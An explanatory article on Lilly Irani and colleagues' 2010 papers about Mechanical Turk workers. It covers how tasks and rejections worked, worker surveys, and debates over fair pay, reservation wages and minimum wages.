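# Lilly Irani's 2010 crowdwork papers: "Sellers' problems in human computation markets" and "Ethics and tactics of professional crowdwork"

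## Mechanical Turk in 2010 and the two papers

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace where businesses and researchers paid people a little money for small jobs that computers did badly, such as labelling a photo, transcribing a snippet of speech or checking whether two catalogue entries described the same product. It opened in November 2005 and, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Computer scientists call the technique human computation, in which people carry out, through software, the steps of a computation that computers do badly. Crowdwork is paid online work of this kind, split into small tasks and offered to a large, open pool of people.

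In 2010 Lilly Irani, then a doctoral student in informatics at the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote two short pieces about the people who did jobs on Mechanical Turk. Most researchers studying Mechanical Turk were buyers themselves, so they had mostly asked how to get good data quickly and cheaply. Irani and her co-authors asked what the work was like for the people doing it and what went wrong for them.

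### One task, from posting to payment

Amazon built the first version of Mechanical Turk to find duplicate product listings in its own store. Vendors kept uploading separate entries for the same product, and the company's engineers could not write a program to detect them. According to Silberman and Irani's *Operating an employer reputation system* (2016), the engineers instead made a site where Amazon employees could pick out duplicates in spare moments at work. Amazon later opened the site to outsiders and added a way to pay them. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside.

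In 2010 most tasks on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon called Human Intelligence Tasks or HITs, paid between one cent and a few dollars. In one of the listings that Silberman and Irani reproduce, a requester (the site's word for a person or organisation that posted work) wanted images of real estate agents and offered 136,725 tasks at four cents each. The whole batch came to $5,469 before Amazon's fee.

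To post a batch like this, the requester made a web form with instructions and a space for the answer, supplied the data for workers to go through, and set the price. The requester chose how many people should do each task, how long each would have, and who could take it. Irani and Silberman, in *Turkopticon* (2013), list the filters: the country a worker claimed to live in, any skill tests they had passed on the site, and their approval rate.

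A worker's approval rate was the share of their submissions that requesters had accepted. A worker with 188 acceptances out of 200 submissions had a rate of 94% and could not take a task posted with the default settings, which required at least 95%.

Workers saw a list of tasks, ten groups to a page, and could preview a task before accepting it. Accepting it started a timer that stayed visible on the worker's screen, according to Amazon's *FAQs*. Workers could return a task if they found that the form was broken or the job was longer than it had looked. If they ran out of time, they lost the task and the site offered it to someone else.

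After a worker submitted an answer, the requester, or often the requester's software, accepted or rejected it. The requester paid only for accepted work but could keep and use rejected answers too. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, so the worker could lose later work as well as the fee. If the requester did nothing, the system automatically approved the work after a delay the requester had set (defined in Amazon's *HIT* documentation for programmers), which could be up to 30 days.

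### A workshop paper and a magazine essay

*Sellers' problems in human computation markets* (2010) is by M. Six Silberman, Joel Ross, Irani and Bill Tomlinson. It appears on pages 18 to 21 of the proceedings of HCOMP, a workshop on human computation held in Washington, DC, on 25 July 2010. Dblp's index of the proceedings, *HCOMP@KDD 2010* (2010), lists it under "Market design", after papers on how workers search for tasks and on a large human computation system.

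"Sellers' problems in human computation markets" starts from the observation that researchers had designed techniques for the buyers of human computation but had hardly explored tools for the sellers, meaning the workers. It describes who the sellers on Mechanical Turk were and sets out eight problems they faced, from uncertainty about payment to low pay. It then lists projects that tried to help and ends with open questions for other researchers. Its 41 references include seven threads from worker forums, along with studies of eBay and of the economics of botnets.

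*Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (2010) came out that winter in XRDS, a magazine for computing students published by the Association for Computing Machinery (volume 17, number 2, pages 39 to 43). Silberman is again the first author, with Irani and Ross but without Tomlinson. Much of the material is the same as in the workshop paper. The essay closes with four open questions, among them "What's fair in paid crowdsourcing?" In *Introduction*, the opening piece of a newsletter on crowdwork ethics, Silberman (2013) quoted the same four questions from the workshop paper.

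"Sellers' problems in human computation markets", written for a workshop, presents workers' troubles as a gap in a research field. "Ethics and tactics of professional crowdwork", written for students who might soon be posting tasks themselves, ties the same troubles to an argument about engineering ethics that it says had gone on for at least forty years, citing Samuel Florman's *Existential Pleasures of Engineering* and Victor Papanek's *Design for the Real World*. It also quotes workers' forum posts and survey answers at some length. It closes by asking whether designers are building systems in which people will treat each other as human beings, or systems that tempt them to treat workers as machines. It adds that none of this is a case against Mechanical Turk as such, since the platform had created work in a time of economic uncertainty.

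### How the authors learned what they report

Irani gathered her first substantial evidence in 2008, when she posted a task on Mechanical Turk asking workers to write a "Workers' Bill of Rights" and 67 people answered. Irani and Silberman later counted 35 who felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, 26 who wanted faster payment, and eight who were unhappy that requesters and Amazon did not respond to their concerns. The eight problems in the workshop paper are the common concerns found by coding these answers.

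Irani and Silberman deliberately chose a provocative question because their only contact with these workers was through a paid form, and they judged that a neutral set of questions would draw less detailed replies. People asked to draft a bill of rights will think of wrongs, so the answers are good evidence of what could go wrong on Mechanical Turk but not of how often it did. Irani and Silberman also wrote that they began "biased – decidedly so" against work cut into such tiny temporary jobs, then found that for each worker who needed the money for rent or groceries, there was another who did tasks for fun or to kill time.

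They also interviewed workers over Skype and took part in the forums where workers traded tips and warnings. According to Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014), whose *Being A Turker* is an independent study of one such forum, Turker Nation, they posted their own questions there too. Some workers called themselves "Turkers". "Ethics and tactics of professional crowdwork" gives no number of interviews and does not explain how the quoted posts were chosen. Forum members were also likely to be the more committed workers. The authors relied on surveys for numbers.

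### Who the workers were

Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University's business school, ran some of the first surveys of Mechanical Turk's workers. They suggested that the worker was typically an American, younger and better educated than average, earning some spare cash. In the site's early years many people instead pictured the workers as the poor of developing countries, doing tedious jobs for very little. Ipeirotis (2008), in *Mechanical Turk: The Demographics*, called this idea of a "virtual sweatshop" a common misbelief. Some 70% to 80% of workers were in the United States at that time, because Amazon paid cash only to people with an American bank account and gave everyone else gift cards.

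Then Amazon began paying workers in India in rupees. In *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2010) attributes the change in the workforce to these rupee payments and the recession. According to the XRDS essay, Indian residents made up 5% of survey respondents in November 2008, 36% a year later and 46% in February 2010, when Americans were down to 39%.

That series needs care because it joins two sets of surveys. The 5% comes from Ipeirotis, who paid respondents one cent. The later figures come from surveys that Ross ran with Irani, Silberman, Tomlinson and Andrew Zaldivar, which paid ten cents. Ross, Irani and colleagues (2010) published the results up to November 2009 in *Who are the Crowdworkers* and noted the difference in pay. Ipeirotis's *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* gives a different figure for the last date. It reports a survey of 1,000 workers from that same February,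 also paid ten cents, in which 46.8% lived in the United States and 34% in India, so US residents were still the largest group.

Chance would not normally produce a twelve-point gap between samples of this size, assuming Ross's February sample was about as large as the earlier ones, which ranged from 512 to 878 people. More likely, the two tasks reached different people, perhaps because the tasks were available at different hours or for different lengths of time. Both teams found a large shift towards India, but the exact split in early 2010 is unknown.

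Money was the main reason people gave for doing the work. In the February 2009 survey of 878 respondents, who could give more than one reason, 91% mentioned wanting to earn money and 42% mentioned passing the time. Ipeirotis found a year later that most respondents did not do tasks for fun or to kill time. Answers about whether respondents depended on the money differed by country.

| | Workers in India | Workers in the US |
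|---|---|---|
| Always or sometimes relied on the income to "make basic ends meet", as given in the XRDS essay | almost a third | about 13% |
| The same, as published earlier by Ross and colleagues | about 27% | about 14% |
| Called it a primary source of income, February 2010 (Ipeirotis) | 25% | 13% |
| Average hourly earnings, by workers' own reports, November 2009 (Ross and colleagues) | $1.58 | $2.30 |

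"Primary source of income" sounds stronger than what Ipeirotis asked. Respondents ticked all the reasons that applied from a list, and the relevant option was "primary" income purposes, with gas, bills, groceries and credit cards as examples. Someone could tick it because they spent the money on groceries, even if a spouse's salary paid for everything else. Read that way, the question is close to the one about making ends meet, which may be why the answers to both look so similar.

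Ipeirotis found that the typical worker put in a day or less each week and often made under $20, though a few made more than $1,000 a month. Ross and colleagues found that a steady 18% of workers spent more than 15 hours a week on crowdwork. The XRDS essay's term "professional crowdworkers" refers to workers like these, for whom crowdwork was a livelihood.

### Whom the surveys missed

All these surveys were themselves tasks on Mechanical Turk, so they reached only workers who chose to take them. Pew Research Center, which later surveyed workers the same way, explains that outsiders could not draw a random sample because workers' contact details were confidential. According to Pew, a paid survey task was the best known method, though less representative than a random sample. Ross and colleagues switched off the 95% approval filter so that any worker could answer.

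Ross and colleagues also checked whether people who mostly did surveys differed from other workers, since 54.2% of their November 2009 respondents did surveys more often than any other kind of task. The two groups were similar in age, gender, education and employment, but the survey regulars were more likely to be American, reported higher incomes, and differed slightly in how much they relied on the money. Ross and colleagues attributed the income gap to surveys often paying less, which would lead workers trying to maximise their earnings to choose other tasks. They thought their own survey had largely avoided this problem because it paid ten cents for about two minutes, or $3 an hour, while workers reported earning about $2 an hour on average.

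In a later talk, *Dynamics and governance of crowd work markets*, Silberman recalled that workers criticising the paper had said the survey paid too little to attract professionals. These professionals spent tens of hours a week on the site, told each other about good tasks as they appeared, and wrote scripts to save themselves clicks. Silberman accepted the point and concluded that the survey probably underestimated how many workers needed the income.

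The workers seem to have the stronger argument. The $2 hourly average includes beginners and dabblers, so a survey that paid more than the average could still pay less than an experienced worker could earn in the same two minutes. If professionals did skip the survey, the share of workers who relied on the income was higher than 13% in the United States and higher than a third in India. Ipeirotis's figures don't provide an independent check, because that survey also paid ten cents but took about three minutes, which is even less per hour. Ipeirotis acknowledged that the pay might have skewed the sample.

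Some error could run the other way. Ross and colleagues warned that respondents might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, to be sure of getting paid, and a worker who guessed that the researchers were interested in hardship might have overstated it. Nobody measured either effect. A survey of this kind also counts all respondents equally, whether they did a single task and never came back or worked forty hours a week. People who depended on the work could therefore have done a much larger share of it than their share of the respondents.

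In the 2013 newsletter, Silberman wrote that the make-up of the workforce had very likely changed again, that computing researchers in the field had published no new demographic studies, and that they might know less about who was on Mechanical Turk than they had in 2010.

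## Workers as sellers: what the description shows and what it leaves out

The 2010 papers describe Mechanical Turk as a market in which requesters buy human computation and workers sell it. Treating workers as sellers changes what counts as a problem. Buyers see workers mainly as a possible source of bad data, but sellers also have practical problems, such as working out which buyers pay and how long a job will take. A requester could be happy with a batch of answers even if workers spent hours of unpaid time on it.

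The market description also suggests where to look for solutions. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* asked how the work would change if workers could see each requester's rejection rate, or the effective wage of a task (the money a worker received divided by all the time it took). Researchers had studied such questions for online auctions, especially eBay, but had barely begun to study them for human computation.

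### Component, hobbyist or employee

Amazon's slogan for Mechanical Turk was "artificial artificial intelligence". This describes the worker as a component that returns an answer when a program requests one. In *What's Fair?*, a report on sixteen months of contact with workers, requesters and Amazon staff, Silberman collected examples of people talking this way. Programmers changed "remote procedure call", the term for one program running a routine on another machine, to "remote person call". The Amazon division that rented out computing power and storage also managed the site. Sharon Chiarella, an Amazon vice-president who worked on Mechanical Turk, told requesters in March 2010 that the company had wanted "to create an API to human judgment". An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another.

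Silberman argued that describing workers as "sellers" fits with describing them as "components", though "seller" might seem more humane. Chiarella also called Mechanical Turk a marketplace, a "catalog of work". In the textbook model of perfect competition, buyers don't care whom they buy from because every unit of the product is the same. Silberman compared the site with a strawberry auction in the French town of Fontaines-en-Sologne, studied by the sociologist Marie-France Garcia-Parpet. The organisers built that auction to match the textbook. They standardised the packaging and seated buyers and sellers in separate rooms so that nobody could collude by gesture. Mechanical Turk showed requesters strings of letters and digits instead of workers' names, which made the workers' labour look just as uniform.

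The same textbook model requires everyone to know the quality and price of what is on offer. Requesters could screen workers by approval rate, but workers could not see how often a requester rejected work. Describing workers as sellers therefore lets them complain that Mechanical Turk, which Amazon called a market, worked badly as one. This complaint would make no sense if workers were described as components.

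Low pay hardly mattered to crowdworkers who did tasks for amusement and treated the money as a bonus, but professional crowdworkers relied on the income. In a 2013 talk, Silberman argued that people care about the conditions of their livelihood differently than they care about the conditions of an entertainment, and that the most important ethical issues therefore concerned the professionals.

Silberman writes in *Human-centered computing and the future of work*, the summary of a dissertation on the years 2008 to 2015, that professionals also did most of the work, although they were a fairly small fraction of the workers. A requester who pictured a hobbyist could therefore have been wrong about who did most of a batch, even if most workers were hobbyists.

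People also moved from one group to the other. Sherry Stanley, a worker in rural West Virginia, at first saw her earnings as "just hobby money", then realised she could earn more and looked for scripts and other workers to learn from. Irani (2025) reprints Stanley's account in *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing*.

The XRDS essay sometimes describes workers as employees too. It discusses unpaid work under the heading "Employers who don't pay", while its open questions for researchers are about "buyers and sellers". The difference matters legally because employees in the United States are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay, and independent contractors are not. Amazon's terms made the workers contractors, as Irani and Silberman (2016) pointed out in *Stories We Tell About Labor*.

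Calling workers sellers affects which remedies for low pay come to mind. If pay is seen as a price, the obvious remedy is better information or a different buyer, whereas if it is seen as a wage, the obvious remedy is a legal minimum. The XRDS essay doesn't propose a legal minimum, though it does mention a lawyer's work on protections for crowdworkers. Using the word "sellers" did not concede that status legally, since a court would look at the terms and working arrangements rather than a magazine's vocabulary.

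Describing workers as sellers helps explain another disadvantage of contractor status. Irani wrote that US antitrust law treats contractors as companies, so workers who agreed on a common rate could be accused of price fixing. They also had no legal minimum rate. Three respondents to the "Bill of Rights" task still liked being contractors and said the design was right for those who did the work by choice.

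### The mutual-benefit argument

A defender of Mechanical Turk could answer complaints about pay and conditions with a short argument from economics:

1. The requester and the worker both chose the trade.
2. People choose a trade only if it makes them better off than their next best option.
3. So the trade made both of them better off.

The authors presented this as "basic economic analysis" and did not dispute it, but wrote that "it tells us nothing about the conditions of the transaction". They asked how the two parties had come to a situation in which such a trade was an improvement. They added that when someone has designed the system on purpose, others have the opportunity to examine those conditions. A worker may take a four-cent task for a reason unrelated to the site's design, such as the closure of the local mine, or because the site's design doesn't show which better-paid tasks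 come from requesters who reject everything.

Silberman's later draft, *Designs for a future crowd work market*, made the same reply more sharply, comparing crowdwork to paying someone $50 to use a ladder after they have pushed you into a deep hole. The comparison fits the rules Amazon wrote, but not the recession or the closing mines, which neither Amazon nor the requesters caused. In those cases, Amazon was more like a passer-by charging for the use of a ladder.

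The authors could also have challenged the premise that people choose what makes them better off. Accepting a task shows only what the worker expected from it. Stanley kept going back to transcription tasks because the prices looked so high, but never reached a decent hourly wage and estimated losing two or three days to them. A worker whose answers the requester rejected ended up with no money and a lower approval rate, which is worse than never having started. The argument that rests on this premise is therefore weakest where workers know least about the requester.

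The authors did not think that workers would be better off without Mechanical Turk. They quoted a forum exchange from late 2009 in which one worker worried that Amazon might shut the site because of spammers, and another pleaded with the first not to say that.

Amazon shut Mechanical Turk in 2026. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) wrote as someone who had worked there full time after a serious illness and had "no meaningful choice". Kauffman also objected that workers were given a month's notice before losing income they relied on. These statements are consistent, because losing a job hurts a person more when it is their only tolerable option. Workers' wish to keep the site open is therefore good evidence that they gained from it, but not that it treated them fairly.

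Does the authors' reply show that anyone was wronged? Philosophers call this problem mutually beneficial exploitation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), someone sells a bottle of water to a hiker lost in the desert for $1,000. The hiker is better off than if there had been no sale, but worse off than if the sale had been fair.

Another of its examples is closer to crowdwork. An hour of a worker's labour is worth $10 to the employer, the worker needs $2 to subsist, and the employer pays $3. The trade creates $8 of gains, of which the employer takes $7 and the worker $1. Both gain, so calling the deal unfair requires a view about what share the worker should have had, or about whether the background conditions were unjust. The authors offered neither, so their reply on low pay only keeps the question open.

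Unpaid work is an easier case because objecting to it doesn't require a theory of fair prices. When a requester rejects usable answers and keeps them, the worker gets no share of the gains.

### Were the sellers selfish?

Most of the workers the authors dealt with seemed more concerned with what was "fair" and "reasonable" than with earning as much as they could at a requester's expense. The authors agreed that some workers behaved as a seller who cared only about money would, spending as little time as possible on each task even if that meant handing in work they knew was poor.

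The authors doubted that most workers would cheat a requester for money. Their evidence was what workers said in interviews, survey answers and forum posts, and they did not check it against the quality of anyone's work. People talking to sympathetic researchers have some reason to present themselves as honest. But the claim is modest, since it allows that the professionals cared about money, as their scripts and shared tips show they did.

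They thought economists' models could perhaps accommodate such people, and in the 2013 talk Silberman recommended one by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In that model people dislike having less than others and may also dislike having more, though no more strongly. For two people, one of whom gets *x* and the other *y*, the first person's satisfaction is

*U* = *x* − α·max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β·max(*x* − *y*, 0),

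where β is at least zero, below one and no larger than α. In the $3-an-hour example the worker gains $1 and the employer $7, so the worker's satisfaction is 1 − 6α. If α is more than one-sixth, that is below zero and the worker will turn the job down, even though refusing brings in nothing. A purely selfish worker has an α of zero and accepts. To apply the model to Mechanical Turk, one has to assume that workers had some idea of what the requester stood to gain, and many had no idea what their answers were for.

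### The lowest wage a worker will take

The authors had heard requesters and Amazon staff say at public events that tasks should be priced "fairly". They looked for a definition of a fair price and considered the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which someone will do a given task.

Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, had found a way to measure it. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to click back and forth between two bars on a screen, in blocks of ten clicks, and paid a little less for each new block. In one experiment, a worker's total pay could approach but never reach ten cents, and the first ten blocks earned five cents. Before each block, the worker saw what it would pay and could stop.

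A worker who took ten seconds a block and stopped after five would have earned about 0.51 cents for the fifth block, or $1.83 an hour. The sixth would have paid 0.47 cents, or $1.70 an hour, so that worker's reservation wage lies between those two hourly rates. The median reservation wage across workers was $1.38 an hour.

The authors called the idea "useful but not definitive", because the global reach of these platforms complicated what a reservation wage meant socially and culturally. They didn't explain how, but a reservation wage depends on a person's alternatives. It is low for someone with rent due and no other work, and it may be low for someone who lives where all wages are low. A requester who pays $1.38 because half the workers will accept it is relying on the half with the lowest reservation wages. In their reply to the mutual-benefit argument, the authors wanted to ask why workers'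 alternatives were so poor, so a definition of fairness that took those alternatives for granted would be circular.

Horton and Chilton's own results give another reason for caution. In theory, a worker's reservation wage doesn't depend on the payments the experimenters offer, but their estimates changed a lot when they changed the price. This was probably because some workers were aiming for a target, such as a total divisible by five, and kept clicking until they reached it. Workers also responded to the price but not to how long each block took. A requester who consulted workers' reservation wages would therefore partly be measuring the effect of their own prices.

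### From fairness to a minimum wage

In *What's Fair?*, Silberman concluded that no objective theory would ever settle what was fair. Requesters and administrators talked about fairness but had difficulty applying it. One software developer, advising a requester on the lowest pay that would still get a task done, said to think about what the work was worth and added, "You have to be fair." Chiarella said Amazon had considered a standard price per task, but requesters could put anything in a task, so the same price could mean very different hourly pay.

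One worker suggested a base of $3 an hour, a low figure chosen with workers in other economies in mind, and was willing to exempt student research and non-profits. The same worker called requesters who paid under $1 an hour thieves. Many of the other demands were about procedure: a decision within a reasonable time, clear instructions, a reason for each rejection and a way to appeal. Silberman remarked that none of this would matter if the workers were computers, and that people who thought of them that way had trouble understanding the complaints. Designers' job was to put such concerns into terms that requesters and administrators could act on. That seems feasible for deadlines and explanations, which a website can enforce, but it doesn't settle how much requesters should pay.

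Seven years later, the workshop paper's four authors did name an amount. In *Responsible research with crowds*, Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues (2017) told researchers to pay at least the minimum wage at the researcher's own location. They argued that most people did crowdwork mainly for the money, that research ethics often asks for more than the law does, and that workers had requested this minimum. One of the new co-authors was Rochelle LaPlante, whose affiliation was listed as "Professional crowdworker".

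They also wanted to undo some damage from an early survey that several of them had worked on. The survey put average earnings below $2 an hour, and other researchers had since cited that figure to justify paying about as little.

Unlike the reservation wage, the rule does not depend on the worker's alternatives. A researcher in California owes the same wage to workers in Ohio and Kerala. But the rule also lets a requester in a low-wage country pay an American far less than the American minimum wage. Silberman and colleagues called it only "a defensible lower limit" and admitted that Mechanical Turk made it hard to follow, because if a task took longer than planned, the requester had to send bonuses one at a time or use command-line tools.

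Such advice to researchers would do little for typical earnings unless it reached the requesters posting large, low-paying batches. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Yet the average requester paid more than $11 an hour. Many requesters, then, were already paying enough, but low-paying requesters posted much more of the work, which lowered earnings. The results also depended on how Hara and colleagues counted unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that a requester then rejected. Because of this unpaid time, a worker paid exactly the minimum wage for time on the task would still have had an effective wage below it.

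Irani later described a different obstacle. Well-meaning requesters, including academics, wanted a quick answer to what a good minimum wage for a task would be, but workers did not broadly accept any answer as legitimate. Even asking could start the kind of forum fight that workers called "mega-drama". Irani thought workers could reach a position only by organising. This fits poorly with the 2017 statement that workers had requested a minimum wage, which relied on guidelines that a group of workers and researchers had drafted. That group presumably did not speak for all workers. But a researcher posting a task this week has to pay something, and paying the local minimum wage does not stop workers from later agreeing to ask for more.

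### Whether people can see each other

Irani and her coauthors suspected that the price was only part of the problem. They reasoned that if people work out what is fair by dealing with one another, a site that gives its users few signs of each other's existence may make fair dealing less likely. When asked in 2009 why workers had no profiles, an Amazon executive said that this kept requesters from discriminating.

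Silberman replied that requesters discriminated anyway, by tracing the location of a worker's internet connection or by asking questions about cricket. Silberman thought the missing social cues mainly made it easier for requesters to forget that workers were people. This was an impression from years of contact with the site, and there was no version of Mechanical Turk with profiles for comparison. Profile photographs would surely have made discrimination easier than questions about cricket did.

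The authors gave their readers in computing a "selfish reason" to care, since many of those readers might end up as human computation workers themselves. They ended the essay by asking whether designers are creating settings in which people treat one another as human beings, a question that applies even if those readers never do such work.

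## Why requesters did not have to answer to workers

A requester who treated workers unfairly on Mechanical Turk usually lost nothing by it. Requesters could reject work and refuse to pay for it without giving a reason, and no public record showed that they had done so. The workshop paper lists eight problems that workers faced, and Silberman quoted the list in the 2013 newsletter. In a talk the same year, Silberman blamed the rejection rule for all of them except the time limits.

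| Problem in the workshop paper | Connection with the rejection rule |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about payment | Workers found out whether the requester would pay only after doing the work |
| Unaccountable and seemingly arbitrary rejections | Requesters owed nobody an explanation |
| Fraudulent tasks | A requester could collect answers with no intention of paying for them |
| Prohibitive time limits | None, since the task expired before the worker could submit it |
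| Long pay delays | Payment waited for the requester's decision, for up to 30 days |
| Uncommunicative requesters and administrators | A requester could ignore complaints and keep the work |
| Workers bearing the cost of requesters' and administrators' errors | A faulty task produced bad answers, which the requester then rejected |
| Low pay | Rejections reduced the effective wage |

The connection is weakest for low pay, because a requester who never rejected anything could still offer a penny for fifteen minutes' work. It also covers only some of the fraud, because a requester running a scam could pay every worker on time and still do harm. An administrator of the Turker Nation forum, quoted in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, told workers to avoid tasks that involved free trials, text messages or personal details, even a zip code. A newcomer who had done some of these tasks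 ended up having to repair a computer.

### What a rejection cost the worker

Silberman described how a requester could exploit the right to keep rejected answers. Suppose the requester's software can tell usable answers from unusable ones. Instead of paying for every usable answer, the requester could have the software reject about half of them at random. With 10,000 usable answers at five cents each, that would cut the bill from $500 to about $250, and the site gave the requester no built-in reason not to do it.

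Suppose requesters have approved 480 of a worker's 500 submissions, an approval rate of 96%. The worker then does 20 tasks from a batch with a broken form, and the requester rejects them all. The worker's rate falls to 92.3% (480 out of 520), below the 95% that requesters commonly demanded. The worker needs 280 approvals in a row to get back to 95% (760 out of 800).

Each rejection takes 19 approvals to balance at a 95% approval rate, so a worker with *A* approvals and *R* rejections needs 19*R* − *A* more approvals to reach 95%. A worker with 100 approvals and 20 rejections needs 280 more. At 30 tasks an hour, that takes more than nine hours, and the tasks have to come from requesters who accept workers below 95%. If each of the 20 rejected tasks paid five cents, the lost pay was only a dollar. The same 20 rejections would barely change the approval rate of a worker with 9,900 approvals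 out of 10,000, so newcomers were the most vulnerable to rejections.

Rejections also lowered workers' effective wage. The worker in the example, who does 30 five-cent tasks an hour, earns $1.50 an hour if requesters accept everything and $1.20 if they reject one task in five.

### What workers could not see

"Ethics and tactics of professional crowdwork" traced many of the problems it described to the fact that requesters knew workers' approval rates, but workers didn't know how often requesters rejected work. Rejection rates affected which tasks were worth taking. In another invented example, suppose one requester offers six cents and rejects 30% of submissions, while another offers five cents and rejects 2%. The first pays an average of 4.2 cents per submission and the second pays 4.9 cents, but workers could see only the offered prices in the task list.

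The asymmetry remained several years later. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied what American workers wrote about Amazon's terms. Workers could look up their own dealings with a requester, but the site's summary covered only the last 45 days. Requesters could also escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, which workers were not allowed to do. Requesters could block workers, which banned them from that requester's tasks and put their whole account at risk. One worker reported a block from a requester they had never worked for.

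### Why Amazon stayed out of it

Under the November 2012 terms that McInnis and colleagues used, requesters could reject work for any reason and still own it, and Amazon took no part in disputes. By July 2026, Amazon's *Participation Agreement* prohibited requesters from rejecting work "without good cause". Workers could report violations, but Amazon still said it was not responsible for resolving disputes, and requesters still owned the work as soon as workers finished it.

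Requesters could reject work even after the site closed. According to Amazon, they had until 30 October 2026, a month after the closure, to approve or reject what workers had already submitted. Amazon would then approve the rest automatically.

Silberman offered a financial explanation for Amazon's attitude. According to the 2013 talk, Amazon charged requesters for posting tasks, so it earned the same whether or not they paid the workers. Amazon's instructions to programmers contradict this. *AWS Tools for Windows PowerShell* states that approving a piece of work triggers a payment to the worker and a fee to Amazon. *ApproveRejectedAssignment*, from an older set of instructions, describes the same two payments when a requester reverses a rejection.

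So Amazon lost its fee when a requester rejected work, at least under the rules in those documents, which may not have applied in 2013. The confusion could have come from the name, since Amazon calls the charge a "HIT listing fee" in *SendBonus*. Amazon therefore had some financial interest in approvals, but it also had reason not to annoy requesters, who brought all the money to the site.

Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011) noted in *The Online Laboratory* that many other online labour markets made buyers put the money in escrow with a third party, so that a buyer could not take delivery and then refuse to pay. Many also offered some kind of arbitration. Arbitrating over a five-cent task would cost far more than five cents, which may be why Amazon didn't try. But a requester who rejected a whole batch made one decision affecting hundreds of people, and Amazon might have been able to afford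 to review that decision once.

### Cheating, faulty software and unclear instructions

The XRDS essay describes requesters who posted large batches at attractive prices, collected the work and rejected it to get it for free. Others did not set out to cheat but relied on software to judge answers because they had too many to check by hand. One worker told McInnis and colleagues that they had entered the code shown at the end of a survey, but the requester rejected the work because it was an "old code". Another lost payment for skipping a translation section that the survey did not contain.

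Unclear instructions caused problems even when the software worked as intended. Workers who did not know what a requester would accept had to guess, and one wrote 50 characters more than the required minimum to be safe. If a worker guessed wrong, the requester got an unusable answer and rejected it, even though the requester had written the unclear instructions.

Workers often could not tell which of these had happened to them, since requesters sent generic messages or none. The requester might not know either. Irani interviewed one who didn't read workers' emails but took a flood of them as a sign of a bug. This requester then fixed the bug but let the earlier rejections stand, so the workers lost as much as if the requester had cheated them on purpose.

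Requesters could correct such mistakes. By 2019 at the latest, Amazon had a command for approving rejected work within 30 days of its submission. McInnis and colleagues also had a bug in one of their tasks, and 36 workers emailed them within minutes. The team's ratings plunged on Turkopticon, the website that Irani and Silberman had built for workers to review requesters. They switched the task off, answered everyone, and ended the day with better ratings than before the bug. Unlike Irani's interviewee, they were watching their inbox and cared about their ratings.

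### The case for rejection

Requesters needed some defence against careless work. If they had to pay for every submission, workers could make the most money by clicking through tasks without reading them. Silberman accepted that the rule discouraged this to some extent, and many workers approved of it. Workers who commented to McInnis and colleagues thought it fair to reject work by someone who had ignored the directions or was obviously trying to scam the requester.

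But rejection discourages careless work only if requesters reject careless work more often than careful work. Suppose a careful worker does 30 five-cent tasks an hour and a careless one does 60. If the requester accepts all the careful answers and rejects four in five of the careless ones, the careful worker earns $1.50 an hour and the careless one earns 60 cents. If faulty software instead rejects one in five answers regardless of quality, the careful worker earns $1.20 an hour and the careless one earns twice as much, $2.40.

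Silberman feared that unfair rejection would also drive good workers away. The economist George Akerlof described a similar process in the used car market in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the cars left on the market are worse and buyers offer even less. On Mechanical Turk, rejecting usable work lowers the effective wage, so some careful workers leave. The average quality of answers then falls, which gives requesters more reason to distrust the workers who remain.

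According to Silberman, Ipeirotis argued that this was happening on Mechanical Turk. But in the same talk, Silberman said that workers found the problems tolerable enough that they did not quit in large numbers. Both could be true if the few who left were unusually good workers, but Silberman gave no figures on who left or how the quality of work changed.

McInnis and colleagues found signs of a milder version, in which workers stayed but became wary. These workers avoided requesters they didn't know and preferred short, simple tasks with obvious right answers. One worker wrote that many spent hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections, and thought this was bad for honest requesters too. An honest newcomer with an unusual task would have had trouble finding workers, for much the same reason that Akerlof's honest seller has trouble getting a good price.

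### How common was unfair rejection?

In October 2008 Irani paid Mechanical Turk workers to write a haiku on any subject, and 49 of them let her publish theirs. Silberman reports that five of the haiku mentioned the requester's right not to pay, which the researchers had already wondered about. One of the five read: "Click, Turk Worker / You may get paid, maybe not. / Accept, Click, Submit."

In the "Workers' Bill of Rights" task that followed, 35 of the 67 answers raised unfair or arbitrary rejection. One worker, complaining of slow payment, had finished a task on 19 September and on 20 October was still waiting for a decision. Five of the 49 haiku had raised rejection. Much of the increase was due to the provocative question in the later task, but the five haiku writers raised rejection when they could have chosen any subject.

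John Horton, then at Harvard, doubted that abuse was widespread. He cited a talk Irani gave in November 2009 as an example of the criticism that workers could not appeal against capricious employers. For *The Condition of the Turking Class* (2010), Horton paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers 12 cents each to answer one question. Some, chosen at random, estimated what percentage of requesters treated workers honestly and fairly, and the rest made the same estimate for employers in their home country.

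In the 192 usable answers, respondents estimated on average that about 69% of requesters and 64% of employers at home were fair. The gap of 5.2 percentage points had a standard error of 3.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Very favourable opinions were clearly more common about requesters. About 44% of those asked about requesters thought that more than 80% of them were fair, compared with 22% of those asked about home employers. Horton concluded that "rampant exploitation is a mis-characterization".

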